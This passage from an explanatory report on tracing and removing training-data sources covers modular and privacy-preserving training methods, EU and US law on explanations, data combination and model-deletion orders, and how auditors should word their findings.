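Removing a source is easier if the developer keeps its contribution separate, for example by leaving documents in an outside store that the model searches when it answers. *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* cites RETRO, an older language model with 7.5 billion weights that reads from such a store, as matching GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The owner can withdraw a document by deleting it from the store, but this removes it completely only if the developer never trained the weights on it and also deletes any copies or summaries.

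Another design, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), trains a separate "teacher" model on each part of the data. The teachers vote on new examples, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before announcing the winning answer. A "student" model learns from these answers. OpenMined's paper gives PATE's accuracy on handwritten digits as 98.5%, compared with 99.2% for a model without the privacy protection. The paper also says that PATE shows which sources supported an answer. Anyone who can see the teachers' votes can tell this, but the student's weights mix the sources together again. If a source withdraws later, the developer has to repeat the vote without that source's teacher and retrain the student.

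### Modules that owners can switch off

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a separate part of a language model. The model is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain several parallel blocks (experts) and a router that chooses which experts process each token.

1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion weights on public text and gives each owner a copy.
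2. The owner adds a new expert to each layer and trains it on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The public model's weights stay frozen, so each owner's expert learns to work with the same unchanging partner.
3. The owner returns the trained module and a short list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text it suits. The data never leaves the owner's computers.
4. The developer combines the modules. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router.

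The full version has eight modules and 37 billion weights, and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The researchers compared a smaller version, trained on public text and three specialist datasets, with models trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Trained together, equal computation but half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
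| Trained together, all the data and twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Keeping the datasets apart therefore lowered the average score by 3.7 points compared with a model trained on the same data, and lowered the code score by almost ten points. FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than a jointly trained model with the same computing budget. Switching off the news module in the full version made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

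This helps an auditor, who can switch off a module to see what the model does without that owner's data, with no retraining. Redundancy is still a problem, because two newspapers may have supplied the same agency story. The auditor should also ask whether the developer tuned the router after combining the modules. This optional step uses public text chosen to resemble each owner's data and adjusts the router entries of all the modules together, so deleting one module may leave a slight trace of its data. Skipping the step lowers the average score from 47.8 to 46.7.

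Modules also don't keep their training data secret. The researchers gave three models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many documents each model continued almost word for word in at least one of ten attempts. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them, 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module.

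Later designs change what the modules contain, which affects what an owner can withdraw. *FlexMoRE* (2026) makes some modules much smaller. *EMO* (2026) lets modules form during training, using only the boundaries between documents, so a module need not correspond to any owner's data.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to later stages of training, with modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for full retraining on everything and 47.8 for retraining without one of the stages. The gap from full retraining was again largest on code, where the model scored 49.9 against 59.6. Freezing the shared layers had worked badly in these later stages, so the researchers let some of the training change them and averaged the results. Switching off a module may therefore leave some of its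 data's influence in the shared layers.

GRAM has a similar weakness, but its developers, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, measured how much it matters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In one experiment, half the batches on these subjects also updated the shared weights. Even so, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that module's data. An approximate unlearning method seemed to work at first, but a little further training reversed most of its effect.

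GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With half the training data unlabelled, filtering missed unlabelled specialist documents, and the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, perhaps because its modules absorbed most of the knowledge in the unlabelled documents. This could matter in practice because many companies don't know where some of their data came from. However, GRAM separates data by subject, and Bank C's data would need its own module.

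### Letting owners choose which predictions to support

The company that runs a modular model still decides which modules it uses. OpenMined proposes "attribution-based control", under which data owners decide how much to contribute to each prediction, and users decide which sources to rely on. A hospital could let its data inform a diagnosis but not an insurer's prices, and a doctor could limit the system to peer-reviewed journals.

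The argument for this is that today's systems bundle all uses together. A hospital has to support every prediction a model might make or none, and most data owners choose none. OpenMined believes that most would support at least some predictions if they could enforce their choice. It estimates in a position paper that people write 55 quadrillion tokens a year, while the largest training sets hold about 20 trillion. Much of that writing is email and messages, so the figures exaggerate how much useful data is missing, but hospitals and banks clearly hold valuable records that developers can't use.

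OpenMined would have owners keep their data, or models made from it, on their own computers and answer requests over a network. Cryptography would enforce their terms, so that they need not trust the developer. Inside the model, the proposal replaces some addition with concatenation, which places numbers side by side, so that 1 and 6 become "1, 6" instead of 7. The paper says that the plan depends on three hypotheses that researchers still have to test:

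- A network can separate knowledge common to many sources from knowledge specific to one, using filters borrowed from privacy research.
- Developers can divide the specific knowledge by source, so that each owner controls a part.
- The separate parts can work together efficiently when a prediction needs several of them.

FlexOlmo supports the idea of dividing knowledge by source. Its combined model usually beat the individual ones, which is some evidence that separate parts can work together. But its datasets simulated what owners might hold, and its shared knowledge came from public text, so it didn't test whether a filter can find the common knowledge in private data.

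A serious objection is that much of a model's value comes from patterns across sources. OpenMined replies that only source-specific knowledge needs to stay separate. Nobody owns grammar or arithmetic, so the model can learn those in shared weights, while a company's manufacturing process stays in a part of the model that the company controls.

The reply works for grammar, but some patterns are neither common to many sources nor specific to one. In the earlier example of synergy, Bank A knew some borrowers' incomes and Bank B knew which of them had repaid. Neither bank's module could learn how income predicts repayment for these people, and a filter for common knowledge wouldn't find the pattern in either bank's data. A system could learn the pattern by joining the records for a particular purpose, but then both banks would have a claim on the result and neither could withdraw its share alone.

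The effect of training on each source separately probably depends on the task. Two of the modular models did worse on code, but in *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), merging separately trained models gave better search results than training one model on all the data. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) shows how a developer could estimate each source's contribution with little compute. The researchers trained a model on each of three sources, averaged the models' weights, and then repeated the averaging with one model left out at a time. The results suggested that academic papers helped the averaged model most, but a model trained on all three sources together might depend on them differently.

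### Limiting what a source can change

Differential privacy limits how much a source can change the model, rather than keeping the source separate. During training, the developer caps the size of each record's gradient, sums the gradients and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. The guarantee uses the same formula as approximate unlearning, but it compares training with and without the record, and it applies from the start.

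If ε is 0.1, a borrower can share her record knowing that no conclusion anyone draws from the model will become much more likely because of it. The same limit prevents an auditor from proving that the lender used the record. Any test with a 5% false positive rate can detect real use at most 5.5% of the time (again with δ at zero). The auditor can still check from the code and logs that the lender applied the promised cap and noise.

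Differential privacy doesn't replace removal. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the limit on a record's influence is never zero, because a model that no record could influence would learn nothing. The limit also grows with the number of records. An ε of 0.1 for one borrower becomes an ε of 5 for a group of fifty, which is an almost useless guarantee, and Bank C's 50,000 borrowers get no protection as a group. An auditor may therefore be able to detect the bank's influence even when she can't detect any one borrower's. Hiding the whole bank's influence would take far more noise, and the model would learn much less from its data.

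Federated learning hides contributions in another way. The banks keep their records, train copies of a shared model on their own computers, and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. Because those changes can reveal information about the borrowers, the banks may use secure aggregation, which lets the server compute only the sum of the changes.

Suppose Bank A wants to raise a weight by 1 and Bank B wants to raise it by 6. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40. Bank A adds it and sends 41, while Bank B subtracts it and sends −34. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 7, but can't work out what either bank contributed, so the method deliberately creates the addition problem. With more banks, each pair agrees on its own random number, and these cancel in the sum.

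An auditor with perfect server logs would see 41 and −34 but could not tell from them which bank had the greater effect. She would have to ask the banks for their original changes and check that these match what they sent. She could do this only if the banks had kept both the changes and the random numbers and had committed to them at the time, for example by publishing hashes. Measuring what the model would have been like without Bank A would require the other banks to train again.

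OpenMined also objects that federated learning gives owners control only during training. Whoever receives the finished model can use it for any prediction. If Bank A leaves, it stops sending changes, but the changes it has already sent remain in the weights.

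## What the law requires, and who answers when sources cannot be traced

Courts may have to decide whether an organisation used people's data lawfully even when nobody can trace how the data affected the result. A Dutch court faced this problem in February 2020 with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system), which the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law let agencies link up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, education, debts and health insurance. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

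### How the court reasoned about SyRI

A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and checked them against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged cases whose total passed a cut-off. Government analysts then reviewed the flagged cases with the real names restored and chose which to report for investigation. A report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

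The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that fraud cost enough to justify some intrusion (the government's uncontested figures included €153 million in social security fraud) and that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The government lost largely because nobody could check the model. It told the court that SyRI compared existing records using a "simple decision tree", but it would not disclose the model or the warning signs, because people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether the description was true. They found it hard to see how a person could defend herself against a risk report, or how someone SyRI had not flagged could know that it had processed her data properly. The government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and the judges saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low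 income or an immigrant background. They did not find that it had done so, but they could not tell from the law whether the safeguards prevented it.

The court's other ground was that no independent body had reviewed all the linked files together. Each agency had to check that its own data was necessary, but the court refused to treat these separate checks as a review of the whole. An earlier Dutch project linked water companies' consumption figures to other household records to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. A water bill seems harmless by itself, but linked to a benefit claim it can suggest that someone who claims to live alone has a partner at home. Reviewers cannot find this kind of synergy by examining one file at a time.

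The ruling kept the general provision that allowed agencies to exchange data, and the judges said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. They also did not rule out a secret model if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy. An independent audit with full access to the model might be such a safeguard, though the court did not say so.

### Reasons for a refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a complaint much like Ana's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and showed her a score that suggested very good credit.

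The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow it. However complex the system is, the explanation must let her understand which of her data it used, and it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

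The invented lender can meet this duty with existing methods. It can resubmit Ana's application without her bank transactions and tell her that her score would have been 5% instead of 8%, low enough for a loan. It can also change the amounts and tell her how much more income she would have needed. An auditor should repeat these tests on the version of the model used to refuse her, because a company's explanation may not match its system. For example, Dun & Bradstreet showed the woman a score that indicated the opposite of the one used to deny her the contract.

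The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It can still apply when a company buys a score from another firm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score counts as such a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling helps much less with questions about sources. The Vienna court that referred the case had asked whether the explanation must cover the origin of the input variables, but the CJEU didn't mention origin in its answer. Another part of the GDPR, Article 15(1)(g), entitles people to any available information about where an organisation got data about them, if they didn't supply it themselves. Ana could use it to ask about her phone records, and one of Bank C's borrowers could use it to ask how the lender got her file. But a company that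 kept no records may have little to disclose. Neither this right nor the right to an explanation would tell Ana how past borrowers' data affected her score.

American lenders must also give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Telling an applicant that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary suggests comparing her points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. This suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. A lender with a neural network has to estimate the points first, and the choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first. Ana's bank transactions account for most of her extra risk relative to the average applicant. But if applicants who only just pass have bank records as poor as hers and cleaner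 bureau files, her main problem relative to them is her bureau file.

US law is more direct about where an applicant's own data came from. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit bureau's report must name the bureau. If the information came from another outside source, such as a phone company, the applicant has 60 days to ask in writing what kind of information it was. Neither rule covers the records of past borrowers used to train the model.

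### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act covers training data only for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 53(1)(d) requires their developers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. The firm also says that developers can disclose less about licensed data than about other kinds.

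Compliance is poor. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects the summaries and grades them using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. AIAL had graded 64 of the summaries for usefulness. Those from the small developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A+, while all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+. These grades are the researchers' own judgement. The AI Office is also investigating compliance, and developers that break the rule risk fines.

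AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named specific websites as of August, although developers are supposed to list the domains they crawled in the template. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive changes with each crawl, so a publisher could not check which of its pages a developer had taken.

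A developer that has kept its crawled pages can easily count them by domain, which is far simpler than measuring each domain's influence on the model. But even a complete summary would not show every publisher whether its content was used, because the template requires only the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A small newspaper missing from the list could still be in the training data.

Some other duties have not started yet. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses cover the origin of training data and the purpose for which personal data was first collected. Those rules would help both Bank C and its borrowers, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated. In the US, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier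 developers from 2028, but this would not apply to a small lender.

### Limits on combining personal data

The EU's Digital Markets Act directly restricts combining data from different sources, but only for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Article 5(2), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a gatekeeper to offer users a specific choice and get their consent before it combines personal data from a core service, such as a social network, with data from its other services or from third parties. The same requirement applies before it uses personal data from a core service in other services that it provides separately.

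The Commission found Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act in April 2025 and fined it €200 million. It concluded that Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data, and that users could not freely consent to the combination of their data (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). Meta (2026) reports that it has appealed. It also committed to offer an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026 (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) thinks the changes still fall short and wants the Commission to consider regular penalty payments until Meta complies.

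Whether training a model counts as combining data is disputed. The European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act fits with the GDPR. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads them as requiring consent under Article 5(2) of the Act to combine a user's data across services for AI training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a narrower view in May 2025, when it ruled on an urgent application against Meta. It thought that putting data from two services into one training set was not "combining" unless the company linked the records of the same user. The final guidelines, which may settle the question, were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *Consultation feedback on DMA, GDPR interplay published by EU Commission, EDPB* (2026).

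An auditor can apply the Cologne court's test, because a join that links two records of the same person should appear in the query logs. The broader reading requires less evidence, only that data from both services entered the same training run. Neither requires measuring the data's effect on the model's weights. Missing logs are a problem for the gatekeeper, because Article 8(1) of the Act requires it to "ensure and demonstrate compliance" (official text, EUR-Lex).

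### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have gone further and made companies destroy models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of customers who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed, in whole or in part, using biometric information from its app's users. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

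The words "in part" in the orders avoid most of the difficulties with attribution, because an auditor has to show only that the company used the data. This is true even if other sources carried the same information, or if removing the data would have changed nothing. Approximate unlearning would not obviously comply, since the orders require the company to delete the model itself.

The cost of complying depends on how the company built its system. If a regulator issued the same order for Bank C's records, the invented lender could retrain cheaply without them. A developer that had mixed them into a large language model might lose months of work and a great deal of money, while one that had trained a separate module on each source could argue for deleting only Bank C's. Both FTC cases were settlements that bind only the companies involved, so they don't show how a court would treat a huge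 model in which the unlawful data was a tiny part. It is also unclear how far such an order reaches. If the lender had used the deleted model's scores to train a second one, the second model would have learned from Bank C's records indirectly, without being trained on them.

### Three answers to untraceable use

When sources cannot be traced, lawmakers could require systems that people can explain, hold whoever uses a system liable for its results, or restrict which sources anyone may combine.

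The case for explainable systems is that other rights depend on them. In the SyRI case, neither the people affected nor the court knew what the model did, so the people could not contest a result and the court could not check for discrimination. When the data is a table of borrowers, an explainable model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. If the lender used the kind of readable model that Amsterdam tried, Ana could see how much each input variable added to her score. But data from all four banks' borrowers would have shaped every curve in that model, so Bank C still would not know what effect its own data had.

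Outcome liability makes the lender pay for harm caused by its model, even if nobody can tell which source was responsible. The lender should pay because it chose the data, earned the profit and could have kept better records. This also gives it a reason to check its suppliers. The approach works well for harm to groups. If the model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants far more often than others, the lender is liable even if it doesn't know whether Bank A's data or Bank C's caused the errors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. It treats software as a product and requires courts to presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.

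That directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help Ana, and her case shows a more general weakness. If her score of 8% is accurate, about 92 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. The lender refuses them all, so nobody learns which 92, and Ana can't point to a bad outcome. Bank C's complaint isn't about outcomes, since its data may have improved the model. If the lender does pay for harm to a group, it may try to recover the money from a bank that supplied false records, and the two will then have to argue about attribution anyway.

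Legal limits on combining sources apply before training mixes them, while an auditor can still see them. They also protect against synergy, which is hard to notice afterwards. If the law barred phone records from credit scoring, Ana would have no complaint about them, and an inspector could check compliance from the list of input variables and the pipeline's logs. A ban on lenders using another bank's records without a valid contract would cover Bank C's complaint.

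A broad ban would harm some borrowers, though. Björkegren and Grissen's results suggest that a ban on phone records would hurt people with little financial history most, and barring lenders from combining data from several banks would probably hurt the self-employed. Even with a ban, the lender might learn much the same things about Ana from her bank transactions.

The best arrangement for the lender would be a narrow restriction, with the other two answers covering what it leaves out. The lender should have to show permission for each source before training, when the evidence is easiest to gather and mistakes can still be reversed. Ana should get an explanation based on changed inputs, whatever type of model the lender uses. Outcome liability should be the fallback for group harms and for cases where the lender has lost or never kept its records.

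### Wording an audit report's conclusions

A court or regulator will rely on an auditor's exact words, so each conclusion should state whether it is established, estimated or not determinable.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records or a repeatable test settle the point | "The model version that refused the applicant on 3 March read her phone records. Without her bank transactions, the same version gives her a score of 5%, which the lender accepts." |
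| Estimated | The figure depends on a sample, a method or a choice of comparison | "Compared with the average applicant, her phone records added about 1 percentage point. We changed the inputs independently of each other." |
| Not determinable | The evidence fits more than one answer | "Banks A and C supplied identical rows for 4,000 borrowers, and the lender kept no delivery logs. We cannot determine whose copies it used." |

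An auditor needs separate wording for statistical evidence that a developer trained on a text. If a publisher planted a random string and the model ranked it first among 1,000 random strings, the auditor could write, "If the developer had not used the page or a copy of it, this result would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance." She should not write that there is a 99.9% chance that the developer used the page, because that probability also depends on how likely such use was before the test. If no text was planted and she ran an ordinary membership test, she should write only that the result "is consistent with use".

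When an auditor's search finds nothing, her report should state what she searched and what she could not confirm: "We searched all the training tables that the lender gave us and found no rows matching Bank C's deliveries. We could not confirm that the lender gave us every table." The statement "we found no evidence of use" would be true even if she had hardly looked.

A finding of "not determinable" should include the reason. Sometimes no record could have identified the source, as when two documents in an assistant's context stated the same fact. In other cases, the company never made the record, lost it, or refused to show it. Without the reason, readers may assume that the technology made tracing impossible when the company had deleted its logs.

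Missing records can hurt or help the lender, depending on which side has the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove it. If the lender cannot produce Ana's consent form, it cannot rely on her consent to use her phone records in credit scoring. If Bank C sued for breach of contract, it would normally have to prove that the lender used the bank's records after the contract lapsed, and a publisher suing over copyright would have to prove copying. If the lender destroyed the evidence, however, a court may hold that against it.

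An auditor shouldn't decide these legal questions, but she can report the facts a court will need: "Under its contract with Bank C, the lender had to keep delivery logs for five years. It could not produce the logs for January to March and gave no reason. We therefore could not verify its statement that it stopped using Bank C's records in January."
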